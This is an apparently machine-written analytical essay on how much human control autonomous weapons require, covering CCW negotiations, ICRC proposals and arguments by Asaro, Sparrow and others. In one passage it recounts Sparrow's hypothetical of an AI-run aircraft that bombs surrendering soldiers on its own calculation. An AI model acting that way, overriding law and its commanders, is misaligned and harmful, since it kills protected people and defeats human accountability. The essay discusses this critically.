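# How much human control autonomous weapons require, and whether it should change as the technology improves

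## Autonomous weapons and the human part in using them

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can identify, select and engage (use force against) targets without further human help. Navies have had guns of this kind since about 1980, mainly to shoot down missiles in the last seconds before impact. Better sensors and machine learning (software that learns patterns from data instead of following rules written by a programmer) now allow armed forces to use such weapons against more kinds of target, in more cluttered places. For more than a decade, governments have argued about what people must still do when a weapon can carry out an attack by itself, and whether that should change as the weapons improve.

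Human involvement is the general term for everything people do in designing, testing, authorising, directing and supervising a weapon. The Center for a New American Security (2015), a Washington think tank, counts the launcher, sensors, targeting process and communications links as parts of a weapon system along with the munition, even when they are on different vehicles or ships. The people involved may therefore include a programmer, a test engineer, a lawyer, a commander and an operator who never meet.

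### From activation to attack

Before an autonomous weapon can attack, people write a target profile, a general description of what it should attack, such as the shape of a type of tank or the radar signal of an air-defence battery. A commander chooses where and for how long the weapon will run, and activates it. The weapon's sensors then measure heat, light, movement, sound or electromagnetic signals, its software compares the readings with the profile, and a match triggers the attack. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, bases its definition of an autonomous weapon on this sequence. None of these steps requires artificial intelligence, and some weapons that work this way are crude.

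The person who activates an autonomous weapon knows what kind of target it will attack, but not which one, exactly where or when it will strike, or who will be nearby. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026), a study in international law, describes a division of labour in which the operator chooses the category of target and the weapon finds a specific target in that category.

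The operators of an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will hit or when, and how much this matters depends on the weapon. The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that entered service with the US Navy in 1980 and that more than twenty other states have since adopted. During an engagement it searches for incoming objects, tracks them, evaluates the threat, fires, and checks whether it has hit, all without operator input. Its crew cannot tell beforehand which missile it will shoot at, or exactly when. But they know roughly where it will fire, because the gun is on their own ship and has a short range, and they can be fairly sure what kind of object it will fire at, because few civilian objects behave like an anti-ship missile.

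The crew of a Harpy has to guess at more. The Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries, is a loitering munition, meaning it flies over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. It searches for radars that are transmitting, compares their emissions with a stored library of hostile signatures, and attacks a match without further human confirmation. At launch, the crew does not know which radar will be switched on, where in the search area it will be, or what will be parked beside it when the munition arrives. The user's uncertainty grows with the size of the area, the length of the flight and the breadth of the target profile, and depends less than one might expect on how sophisticated the software is.

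Some weapons are hard to classify as autonomous or not. A homing missile fired at a particular radar steers itself, but governments generally don't count it as autonomous because the pilot has chosen the target. The ICRC treats mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons because a vehicle or a footstep sets them off without human intervention. Sari replies that a mine only reacts and does not choose between possible targets. Opinion is divided even on the Phalanx. Sari recounts that the United Kingdom argued in 2018 that the gun detects targets by parameters its controller has set but does not select them by its own reasoning. Decision-support systems, meaning software that proposes targets or plans, fall outside the definition because a person must approve their output before a weapon is fired.

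### In, on and out of the loop

In public discussion, people usually classify these weapons by the operator's place in the "loop" of sensing, deciding and firing. The scheme comes from the campaign group Human Rights Watch, and *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), reproduces it. A person is in the loop when the weapon can attack only on that person's command, and on the loop when the weapon attacks by itself but the person supervises it and can override it. People are out of the loop when the weapon selects and attacks targets with no human input after activation.

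These labels are a poor guide to the quality of control. Suppose an operator in the loop must approve each target that a computer proposes, but has ten seconds for each and sees only a coloured box on a screen. Every attack requires the operator's command, but that command adds almost no control. Sari observes that automation can already reduce an operator's decision to confirmation, and some delegations have worried that having a person rubber-stamp targets would be enough to exclude a weapon from the legal category.

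An operator on the loop may be no better placed. A stop button is useful only to someone who can see what is going wrong and has time to press it, and the ICRC discusses weapons that select and engage targets too fast for anyone to intervene. The out-of-the-loop category includes both a radar-hunting munition that a navy sends over open sea for half an hour and the same munition circling the edge of a city for much longer. A cautious commander could reasonably prefer the unsupervised half-hour at sea to the ten-second approvals.

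The labels describe only the moment just before firing. They leave out the testing, the profile, the search area and the time limit, which provide nearly all the control over a weapon like the Harpy.

### Judgement and control

"Human judgement" and "human control" are more useful terms than "the loop". Human judgement is a person's assessment of whether an attack is lawful and should go ahead. Human control is the means by which people make a weapon's behaviour and effects follow that judgement. A person can have one without the other. An officer who sees that a school bus has entered the search area can judge whether the attack should go ahead, but has no control if the munition can't be recalled. An operator may also have a working abort switch but, with no picture of the target, not know when to use it.

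Governments have disagreed over whether to speak of "human control" or "human judgement". Most used "human control" from the start, according to Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, while the United States considered "human judgement" more meaningful and Australia objected that people could interpret "control" in contradictory ways. The US Department of Defense's own directive likewise requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". By 2025 most states wanted both terms because they thought judgement and control serve different functions and lawful use requires both, as Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) report in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*.

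Control can be direct or indirect. Direct control is exercised while the weapon operates, such as by approving or stopping an attack. Indirect control comes beforehand, through design, testing and limits on targets, area and time. The ICRC asks for both. It wants limits on the type of target and on the duration, geographical scope and scale of use, and it would confine these weapons to places where no civilians are present. It also wants effective supervision, with the ability to intervene and deactivate the weapon. Current practice already combines the two kinds of control. According to the ICRC, operators supervise almost all autonomous weapons in real time, and many of the weapons are fixed in place. One of the main disagreements in the debate is over how much indirect control can make up for missing direct control.

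### The legal rules

International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, has no general rule on autonomous weapons, so the argument depends on older rules that apply to every weapon.

The principle of distinction requires attackers to target only combatants and military objectives, not civilians or civilian objects. In an example from the ICRC, a weapon set to strike utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over could also hit similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians.

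The proportionality rule forbids an attack when the attacker expects civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. A strike on a minor radar post may be proportionate when the hillside around it is empty, but disproportionate an hour later if a column of refugees has stopped beside it.

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets out the precautions required in an attack. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, choose means that keep civilian harm low, and cancel or suspend the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. If a commander has two suitable weapons and only one lets an operator call off the strike, the commander may have to choose that one.

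Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that the state must repeat this legal review if learning software later changes how the weapon selects its targets.

These rules are harder to apply when the user does not know the target. An object can be a lawful target because of what it is or how someone is using it. A tank or a warship is a military objective by its nature and will probably still be one in two hours, but a hotel that houses troops is one only while it houses them. The rules are even harder to apply to people, because a soldier who is wounded or surrenders gains protection within seconds, and the ICRC doubts that a generalised profile can capture the many ways this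 happens.

The ICRC concludes that because the rules address people, people must judge whether attacks are lawful, and that activation is the last moment at which they can do so. They must then be satisfied that every strike the weapon might make, over the whole area and the whole period, would be lawful. According to the ICRC, this is feasible only under tight limits.

Sari disagrees about the timing, arguing that Article 57 concerns the actual object under attack, not its class. Knowing that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets does not settle whether the object the sensor has detected is a launcher or a lorry. Nobody can finish that verification at activation, so some of it must happen afterwards, either by a person still in contact with the weapon or by the weapon's own matching process. The ICRC would not accept the matching process as a legal assessment, since it holds that people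 cannot delegate such determinations to machines. Sari's point about the individual object seems right as a reading of the text, and it creates a difficulty for both sides. It counts against the idea that good planning alone can discharge the duty, but it also raises the possibility that a machine might properly do some of the verifying.

### The talks in Geneva

States have mostly discussed these questions under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons whose effects are excessively injurious or indiscriminate. Separate protocols cover particular weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The convention has 128 parties (Le Poidevin, 2026), and its meetings decide by consensus, so a text passes only if no party objects. After each session, the chair drafts a report, and the parties adopt the final version by consensus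 (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Some states would like to move the subject to the UN General Assembly, where a majority can adopt a resolution.

Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* gives a chronology of the talks. In 2013 the parties agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts, and they held such meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016. At the end of 2016 they created the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), a formal body open to all parties. It first met in November 2017 and concluded that international humanitarian law (IHL) applies fully to these weapons. In 2018 the group agreed on ten possible guiding principles and listed four ways forward, ranging from a binding treaty to no new legal measures.

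An eleventh principle followed in 2019, and the parties adopted the whole set that November. Progress then slowed. The group could not agree on a substantive report for its 2020 round, which ended in April 2021 with a summary by the chair, and it reached no agreed conclusions in its later 2021 sessions either. The United Nations' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) records that the Sixth Review Conference of December 2021 continued the group's work. That report was short and largely restated that states are responsible for their wrongful acts. The 2023 report had more content. It concluded that states should limit the types of target and the duration and scope of operations, train their operators, and not deploy a weapon that cannot comply with the law. Late that year the parties gave the group a new mandate, running until 2026, to formulate by consensus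 the "elements of an instrument" without deciding in advance whether it would be binding.

The need for consensus also shaped what the group could say about the human role. Earlier reports had used the phrase "human control". In 2019 the American delegation insisted on removing it as a stand-alone phrase from the final report, and the group did so, although most states used the term and several protested.

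### What the 2019 principles left open

The eleventh principle, listed third as principle (c), is the closest the group came in those years to answering how much human involvement a weapon needs. It provides that human-machine interaction may take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life and should ensure that any use complies with international law. Under the principle, states deciding how much interaction a weapon needs, and of what kind, should weigh several factors. These include the setting in which the weapon will operate and the "characteristics and capabilities" of the whole system.

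Principle (c) made the required degree of human involvement variable and named the weapon's capabilities as one of the factors it depends on. The principle is compatible with either more or less human involvement as capabilities increase. If a new version of a radar-hunting munition makes fewer mistakes in telling military radars from civilian ones, one may argue that it needs less supervision. But if the new version can also stay in the air three times as long and recognise trucks, its user knows less about what it will hit, which is a reason for more supervision or tighter limits. "Capabilities" covers both accuracy and reach, and the principle does not specify how much weight to give either.

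The principle also sets no minimum level of human involvement and does not specify who should judge a weapon's capabilities, or on what evidence, though a commander or weapons designer would need to settle these matters. It measures human involvement by legal compliance, whereas Austria, Brazil and Mexico argued that ethics requires direct human agency in decisions to use force, whatever the law allows. Principle (b) requires people to retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, since "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". But a state can hold a commander responsible for a weapon that the commander could not stop, so requiring responsibility does not determine how much control people must have.

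Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin report that the states present could not agree on the type and degree of control required at each stage of a weapon's life. The 2019 report therefore listed the matter as needing further clarification. Principle (c) gained consensus, probably because each side could interpret it as supporting its own position.

### The 2026 characterisation

Before states can decide how much control a weapon needs, they have to agree on which weapons they mean, and that took until 2026. India, Japan, Singapore and others wanted to cover only systems that do all three of identifying, selecting and engaging targets, so that guided missiles would be excluded. New Zealand, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and others thought that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and that adding "identify" would narrow the scope too far. A draft from November 2024 used "identify and/or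 select, and engage", one from May 2025 used only "select and engage", and "identify" returned that December. States also disagreed over the word "lethal". China, Israel, Russia and the United States wanted to keep it, while most states wanted to remove it because a weapon may maim people or wreck buildings without killing anyone.

On 4 September 2026 the group adopted its report, including the separately contested language on human judgement and control. Under paragraph 25, a lethal autonomous weapon system is a combination of weapons and other technology "operating together". The combination must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", and of causing loss of life, with no human operator intervening. The definition kept all three verbs and the requirement of lethality, though it worded the latter at greater length. *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026),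 an AFP story in Geo News, called the text a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. The text went forward to the review conference scheduled for 16–20 November in Geneva, which Travers (2026) previewed in *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’*.

A month later, Sari returned to the words "capable of" in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), published on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, and argued that they broaden the text considerably. Modern forces link sensors, computers and weapons in networks, and the sensor that finds a target and the computer that checks it may change from hour to hour. Read literally, the paragraph could cover a sensor or an analysis program merely because it is capable of contributing to an autonomous attack. States might then have to put equipment that is not a weapon through an Article 36 review. Earlier drafts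 guarded against this by requiring that the components be "functionally integrated" with the weapon. The chair of the talks said that "operating together" means the same thing, but Sari doubts this.

The literal reading can be challenged. The adopted sentence requires the combination to be capable, not each part, so a lone sensor would not qualify. The June 2026 draft already set a test of capability too, since it referred to components that "can" identify, select and engage. Most of the widening appears to come from the looser phrase about operating together. Sari's worry still matters in practice, because nobody can list in advance which combinations exist in a network that rearranges itself.

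The wording has a simpler effect on whole weapons. A gun that can fire with or without an operator's approval remains capable of attacking without intervention even when its crew approves every shot. The same reasoning applies to lethality, because a Phalanx normally destroys missiles but could also bring down a crewed aircraft. This broad scope suits the ICRC. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), circulated in August, called the draft characterisation the foundation for all the provisions that follow and urged states not to reduce its scope. States that already rely on defensive guns and homing missiles have an interest in a narrower scope. Sari expects the unresolved questions to resurface in any future negotiation.

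## The view that a minimum of human control must never be given up

The ICRC wants a broad characterisation because it hopes to attach limits to every weapon the text covers, and it wants some of those limits to hold however good the technology becomes. Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, take the same view, as do many governments in looser terms. The ICRC cites a statement by 70 states at the UN General Assembly in 2022 on the need for people to exert "appropriate control, judgment and involvement" over weapons. Because "appropriate" does not specify a level of control, states that would let control vary with the situation can also use the word.

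Supporters of a fixed minimum base their case on law, responsibility and human dignity. Better technology could address some of these concerns, but not all.

### Duties that only people can hold

The ICRC begins its legal argument with the point that states and armed groups are abstractions, so the law of war works only if people apply it. Applying the rules takes interpretation as well as measurement. A civilian who steals weapons from a military base for personal gain keeps legal protection, but one who steals them to help the enemy is a lawful target for as long as they are taking part in the hostilities. A sensor might record the same movements in both cases. White flags also need interpretation, since some states read one as surrender and others as an offer to talk. The ICRC therefore insists that a person make these judgements and stay accountable for them.

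Asaro (2012), a philosopher of technology, gives a version of this view in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* that does not depend on what machines can do. Asaro separates the empirical question of whether a machine could make judgements about using force acceptably well from the moral question of whether it should make them at all. Armed forces delegate authority down a hierarchy, but each person who receives it also takes on the duty to use force properly, and whoever delegated it must still supervise. A machine cannot take on duties, so Asaro thinks nobody may delegate the decision to use force to a machine. Asaro compares this to a court, where due process is a right to have people consider whether a rule fits one's case, and a program would not provide that even if its verdicts were more accurate.

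The comparison with a court fits war poorly, because a soldier may lawfully shoot an enemy combatant who has had no hearing. The point about duties is stronger, but it does not rule out relying on machines to carry them out. A commander who uses a good radar to identify aircraft has not handed a legal duty to the radar. The ICRC itself accepts that machines can do technical tasks, provided that people judge whether those processes are good enough for the attack to be lawful. A more capable weapon could meet that test more often, but however much the technology improves, a person would still have to apply the test and understand the weapon and the situation well enough to do so.

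The ICRC tries to derive stricter requirements from the law by treating every strike as an attack that starts when the weapon is activated. One of its reasons is that no person can assess the attack after that, which will look circular to anyone who accepts Sari's point about verification. Its analogy with mines is better, because under the CCW's amended protocol on mines, several rules that usually govern attacks apply from the moment soldiers lay the mine.

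### Someone to answer for the deaths

In *Killer Robots*, the philosopher Sparrow (2007) imagines an aircraft, run by an artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned. It bombs them because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, or to frighten other soldiers who are watching. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks who should be charged when the aircraft does it.

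The argument starts from the premise that in a just war someone must be answerable for each death. Sparrow regards this as the least respect that soldiers owe their enemies. Relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why, and courts could not prosecute war crimes if nobody were responsible. When an autonomous weapon kills someone, the designers, the commanding officer or the machine itself might be held responsible. But the more the decision was the machine's own, the less fair it is to blame the people who built or deployed it, and it is hard to see what holding a machine responsible would mean. If none of them can be held responsible, using the weapon is wrong. Sparrow thinks anti-personnel mines fail the same test, because nobody takes responsibility for whom they kill.

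Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, replies that the military chain of command can solve the problem because it already spreads responsibility across many people. Sparrow's argument also applies only to a machine with something like beliefs and aims of its own. He says in his original paper that "fire and forget" weapons raise no ethical questions beyond those of other long-range weapons, so the argument has little force against a Harpy. Nine years later, in *Robots and Respect*, he suspected that the argument relied on a more demanding idea of autonomy than some of the weapons then in development would meet.

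A simpler version of the argument does not assume that the machine has aims. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026), delivered at the Geneva talks that March, holds that accountability can be meaningful only if people have meaningful control over the weapon. The ICRC compares using a weapon whose effects the user cannot predict to firing blind. A commander who fires blind is reckless and can fairly be blamed for what follows, so there may be no gap in responsibility. But the commander is to blame for deciding to use an unpredictable weapon, and the practical rule is much the same as Sparrow's, which is not to use it.

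Better technology could strengthen or weaken this argument. Thorough testing and more predictable software would help a commander foresee what a weapon will do. But a weapon that keeps learning during its mission, or that handles a wider range of situations, may become harder to predict even as its average performance improves.

### Killing by target profile

The argument from dignity concerns how a person comes to be killed, and it would apply even if every victim were a lawful target. Heyns, then the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings, put it to the UN Human Rights Council in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013), which called for national moratoria on these weapons. The report doubted that the weapons could comply with the law, and added that they may be unacceptable even if they could, because robots should not have the power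 of life and death over human beings. JURIST's *UN rights expert calls for ban on lethal autonomous robotics* (2013) quotes Heyns as saying that machines "lack morality and mortality". Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* treats dignity as the principle underlying the rights to life and to a remedy, and concludes that fully autonomous weapons would undermine it.

Asaro connects dignity to the law. In his account, a soldier who applies the principle of distinction both sorts people into civilians and combatants and considers a life before taking it. A weapon can use a target profile to sort people without that consideration.

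Sparrow's 2016 article gives the most careful version of this view. It starts from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's view that even in war people must treat those they attack as persons. A soldier who checks whether someone is a combatant acknowledges that this person might have a right not to be attacked. When a machine picks the target, nobody decides whether that particular person should live or die, and this relation between persons seems to be missing.

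Sparrow then finds a weakness in this reasoning. If the weapon is only a tool, the relation holds between the officer who launches it and the people it kills. The officer does not know who they will be, but neither does an officer who fires a cruise missile at distant coordinates. People who lay mines do not know either, and the victim is not even determined until someone steps on one. If respect is possible with those weapons, it should be possible with autonomous ones.

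So Sparrow falls back on social convention. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes no suffering, but it is a war crime because it expresses contempt, and what counts as mutilation depends partly on how a society understands the act. Surveys have found strong hostility to letting robots kill. Sparrow argues that if most people think using such a weapon expresses contempt for human life, then it does, and that is enough to justify a treaty. Sparrow admits that this makes the case against the weapons much weaker than their opponents would like.

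*Robots and Respect: A Response to Robert Sparrow* (2016), a reply in the same journal, calls the distinction between autonomous and accepted weapons illusory. Mines are arguably a poor example of an accepted weapon, since most states have banned the anti-personnel kind, but the ICRC traces that ban to the indiscriminate effects of mines, so it is weak evidence that states were protecting dignity. Artillery is a harder case for supporters of a minimum. Gunners who shell a trench give no thought to any individual in it. They do choose the place and the moment, whereas the user of an autonomous weapon supplies a description of the target and lets the sensors determine where and when to strike. That difference is real, but it is hard to see why it should matter so much more than everything the two deaths have in common. The objection therefore seems to succeed against the claim that autonomous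 weapons are undignified in a way no accepted weapon is. It does not refute the claim that a society may decide to draw a line here, as societies have done with the treatment of corpses.

Greater accuracy would not rebut an argument of this kind, because it does not depend on the weapons making errors. (Human Rights Watch also objects to algorithmic bias, which engineers might be able to reduce.) If the argument rests on shared attitudes, though, it could weaken as people get used to the weapons.

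The argument also applies to weapons that target vehicles. When a weapon matches a tank to a profile and destroys it, the crew dies without anyone having considered them as individuals either. If killing by profile is wrong, it is hard to justify limiting the objection to weapons that look for human bodies, as most proposals do.

### What the ICRC would prohibit and restrict

In its December 2025 paper the ICRC proposes two prohibitions and a set of restrictions. One prohibition covers weapons whose effects the user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, because of either their design or how and where someone uses them. The user has to know what the sensors measure, what the target profile contains, and how darkness, weather or enemy deception might disrupt them. The standard is "a reasonable degree of certainty". The ICRC expects this to rule out weapons that change their behaviour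 through learning after activation, and some swarms, whose members can interact in ways nobody planned.

At one point the paper lists weapons that "incorporate machine learning" as likely failures, but it does not specify whether they must keep learning in use. Engineers can train an image recogniser in a laboratory and stop its learning before the weapon is used, so a rule against every trained system would cover far more weapons than a rule against learning during an attack.

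The other prohibition covers weapons designed or used to target people directly. A sensor may fail to distinguish a soldier putting down a rifle to surrender from one about to fire it. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law. A swarm that could not recognise surrender or unconsciousness might leave no survivors, which could violate the old rule against denying quarter. In August 2026 the ICRC added that police forces might adopt these weapons and that armed groups and criminals might acquire them.

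Most of these reasons concern what sensors and profiles can do. A weapon that recognised surrender as reliably as a good soldier would considerably weaken the legal case for this ban. The danger of misuse and the ethical objection would remain. The December paper mentions the ethical objection in support of the ban, although it leaves ethics and accountability outside its scope.

All other autonomous weapons could attack only military objectives by nature, such as tanks and warships, and not civilian objects that troops are using temporarily, such as a requisitioned bus. This limit would reduce mistakes but not eliminate them. Sparrow points out that children climb on decommissioned tanks in playgrounds, and that a warship whose guns are destroyed and whose whole crew is working to keep it afloat may look the same on radar as one that can still fight. The ICRC's limits on duration, area,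 scale and the presence of civilians would therefore apply as well.

Earlier treaties follow a similar pattern. A 1907 convention required contact mines at sea to become harmless once their users lost control of them. States restricted land mines in 1980 and tightened the restrictions in 1996. A year later, most of them banned anti-personnel mines outright. States prohibited blinding lasers before anyone had fielded them, and the ICRC argues that full compliance was possible because no army had to give up a weapon it already had.

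States have so far been reluctant to accept the parts of this scheme that go beyond existing law. Earlier drafts in the Geneva talks limited targets to military objectives by nature, but the July 2026 draft omitted that limit and did not prohibit targeting people. The ICRC proposed to restore the limit and to outlaw weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", wording close to that of the mine ban. It urged states to adopt the draft as a basis for negotiations and said that any treaty would need both additions.

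Human Rights Watch made a similar compromise in 2026. Early that year it asked for explicit bans on systems that target people and on those that inherently lack meaningful human control. By 1 September, in its *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it was prepared to leave the ban on targeting people to later negotiations. It put more weight on keeping the draft's paragraph on human judgement and control, which required a responsible chain of command, limits on each operation, a means of deactivating the weapon, and a guarantee that only a person could change its targets or mission. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, reports that in September 2025 Brazil declared on behalf of 42 states that they were ready to negotiate from the chair's draft. This shows wide support for a treaty, but not that all 42 would accept a ban on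 targeting people.

### How rigid the minimum is

Asaro's version of a fixed minimum is fairly close to what critics sometimes picture, an operator who must approve every shot. Asaro wants a trained person with time to deliberate to make an informed decision about each use of force. The ICRC asks for less, requiring supervision and a means of intervening only "to the maximum extent feasible". Where these are not feasible, the weapon must be able to destroy or neutralise itself. Under this scheme, a radar-hunting munition out of contact with its crew over empty sea could be lawful if it met the other conditions.

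The ICRC's scheme also sets no numerical limits on flight time, search area or engagements, although one of the treaties it cites as a precedent does use a number. Under that treaty, a weapon falls outside the definition of a cluster munition only if, among other things, it carries fewer than ten submunitions. Without fixed limits, a commander in an empty desert could search a larger area for longer than a commander near a town. Even the prohibition on unpredictable weapons could cover different systems as the technology changes, since a system that nobody can sufficiently explain today might be allowed in ten years.

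The ICRC's scheme always bans targeting people, limits targets to military objectives by nature, and excludes places where civilians are present. Within those limits, much of the scheme varies with the circumstances. The drawback of this flexibility is that the words "feasible" and "sufficiently" leave each state considerable room to interpret its obligations in its own favour.

### The civilians a minimum might fail to save

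A minimum of human control that stays fixed however much the technology improves might one day forbid a weapon that would have spared civilians. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that machines could come to obey the law better than soldiers do, and Heyns noted that if they did, there might be an obligation to use them. For example, a robot that cannot tell whether the person ahead is a civilian could move closer and hold its fire until someone shoots at it, while a frightened soldier may shoot at once.

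Asaro answers that a machine that is better than people at telling civilians from combatants should advise a person instead of replacing one. This is a good answer unless an enemy jams the link to the weapon or an engagement lasts only seconds, which leaves no time to take advice. Those situations are among the main reasons armed forces want autonomy.

Sparrow answers that the comparison with soldiers sets the wrong standard. An army that negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants cannot excuse itself because others kill three. People are able to obey the rules, so it is reasonable to expect perfect compliance from them, and a force that sends out a machine it knows will sometimes fail has accepted those failures in advance. Sparrow adds that local support for the machines would not settle the matter. Some people reportedly preferred drones to the Pakistani army, but they were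 choosing between two threats that others had imposed on them. This point about consent is persuasive. The demand for perfection looks too strong, since a general who sends out tired conscripts also knows that some of them will make fatal mistakes, and the law requires only feasible precautions.

Supporters have a better defence, which is that a limit on autonomy is hard to maintain once it allows exceptions. Heyns recalls that militaries first used both aeroplanes and drones only for surveillance, then armed them once doing so offered an advantage. Asaro worries that a series of small steps, each acceptable by itself, could lead to an outcome nobody would have agreed to. If a rule exempted weapons that were good enough, each government would decide whether its own weapon qualified, probably in wartime and using test data that no one else could see. A flat prohibition might lead to more deaths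 in some cases and still save lives overall by keeping worse weapons out of use.

This defence appeals to consequences, so evidence could defeat it. If a weapon that targets people reliably spared civilians, and outsiders could confirm this, the case for the prohibition would be weaker. Supporters who would keep the prohibition even then must argue from dignity and accept that it may lead to some civilian deaths. The ICRC's scheme reduces this risk by allowing ship-defence guns and strikes on radars in unpopulated areas. But its fixed limits rule out weapons that target people and weapons used among civilians, where a more accurate machine could save the most lives.

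## The view that the degree of control should vary with the situation

Much of the ICRC's scheme already varies with the circumstances, and many governments would let the whole requirement vary. They hold that a person must always have control, but that the amount, kind and timing of that control depend on the weapon, the place and the mission.

European states have persistently argued that the degree of human control should vary with the situation. In 2025, eleven of them, including France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden, submitted a joint paper on the "human element", included in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025). Germany holds that the required level of control depends on the operational context and on the weapon's characteristics and capabilities. France holds that the degree and timing of control depend on the system,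 the context and the mission plan, according to the Lieber Institute's *Unity in Principle, Variation in Practice* (2026). In their *Working paper* (2025), submitted that November on behalf of 42 parties, Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland noted a growing convergence around "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

Canada was not among the 42. It co-sponsored a set of draft articles with the United States, the United Kingdom and eight other states. *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* (2024), by the British advocacy group Article 36, notes that an earlier set of draft articles, from Australia and others, barred anyone from using an autonomous weapon whose effects they could not anticipate and control. Such a rule sets the required result without specifying how to achieve it.

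### Why one level does not fit every weapon

The main argument for varying control is that the same machine function can be fairly safe in one use and dangerous in another. iPRAW, an international panel of researchers on the regulation of autonomous weapons, gave the example of a system that can both shoot down incoming munitions and fire back at their source. The panel thought careful design and continued supervision could provide enough control for shooting down munitions. Before a counterattack, someone has to understand the situation at the source of the fire and judge whether striking it is lawful, because the launcher may be in a schoolyard. A single required level of control would be either needlessly strict for the first task or too weak for the second.

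Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, make the same complaint about the uniform formulas that governments and campaigners have proposed. The Dutch government held that commanders exercise enough control when they plan an attack. That may be true of an attack on a bunker whose position they already know, but not of one using a weapon that loiters in search of targets nobody has located yet. At the other extreme, a ban on all autonomy would outlaw the Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome, even when armed forces use them only to defend against shells and missiles.

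The legal duties of precaution and proportionality also depend on the circumstances of each attack, so a rule that required the same degree of human control in every attack would be poorly suited to upholding them.

The view is easier to defend if one separates the standard from the means of meeting it. Stop Killer Robots made this distinction on 1 September 2026, in a debate transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The campaign welcomed the removal of a reference to an "appropriate level" of control. It said the level should always be the same, namely sufficient, while the measures that achieve it may vary. This narrows the dispute with supporters of a fixed minimum to whether some measures are necessary in every case.

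### Three levers

SIPRI's *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020), a joint study with the ICRC, gives the most practical account of what "sufficient" control could mean. Users must be reasonably certain of the weapon's effects in the place where they use it. They must also exercise judgement and intent in the particular attack, which means having real influence over how the weapon behaves. The study describes three kinds of control for meeting these conditions.

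One way to exercise control is to restrict the weapon itself. Designers and users can limit what it attacks, how far it travels, how long it searches and how much explosive it carries. They can also narrow the target profile, mark hospitals and schools as places it must not strike, and make it shut down or destroy itself if it leaves its area.

Users can also control the environment by choosing a place without civilians or by keeping civilians out with fences, warnings and exclusion zones for ships and aircraft. Keeping civilians out has a poor record on land. Armies fenced and signposted minefields, but the fences and signs did not protect civilians well enough.

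The remaining means of control is human supervision, which includes watching the weapon, vetoing an attack and switching the weapon off. Supervision depends on a communications link, a display that shows the operator what is actually there, a delay short enough for a command to take effect, and enough people. Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, whose research SIPRI cites, calculated that a safe crew needs one person for each vehicle, one for each payload and one safety officer. By that formula, a single munition with one payload needs three people, and twenty such munitions need 41.

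SIPRI and the ICRC tested the scheme at a workshop in Stockholm in June 2019, using fictional but realistic scenarios on land, at sea and in the air. They varied the presence of civilians, the target profile, the sensors, the communications and how long the weapon could loiter. No single combination of measures suited every scenario, though most scenarios seemed to need all three types of measure to some degree.

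### A gun at sea and a munition over a town

Suppose a warship in open sea sets its defensive gun to fire automatically. The limits on the weapon are tight, because the gun cannot leave the ship, has a short range, and is set to fire at small objects that approach at high speed. The limits on the environment are also fairly tight, because few civilians are nearby and the crew can warn ships and aircraft to stay away. Supervision is looser, because although the crew can switch the gun off, nobody can assess each missile in time if several arrive at once. SIPRI argues that stricter limits on the weapon and the environment must make up for what the supervisor cannot do, and in this case they plausibly do.

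If the ship sails into a busy strait, the crew loses much of its control over the environment. It can compensate by blocking the gun from firing towards the shipping lane, raising the speed an object must reach before the gun will engage it, or requiring an operator to approve each engagement. Each measure gives the crew more certainty about what the gun will hit but weakens the ship's defences, so a commander who knows how likely an attack is should decide whether to use it.

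Suppose an army sends a loitering munition over a town to destroy a mobile air-defence radar. The army has little control over the environment because it does not hold the town. It cannot fence off streets, and residents may ignore a warning or have nowhere to go. But it can restrict the weapon by loading the signature of only one radar model, fitting a small warhead, and limiting the search to a few streets and ten minutes. These restrictions make the munition much less likely to hit the wrong kind of object.

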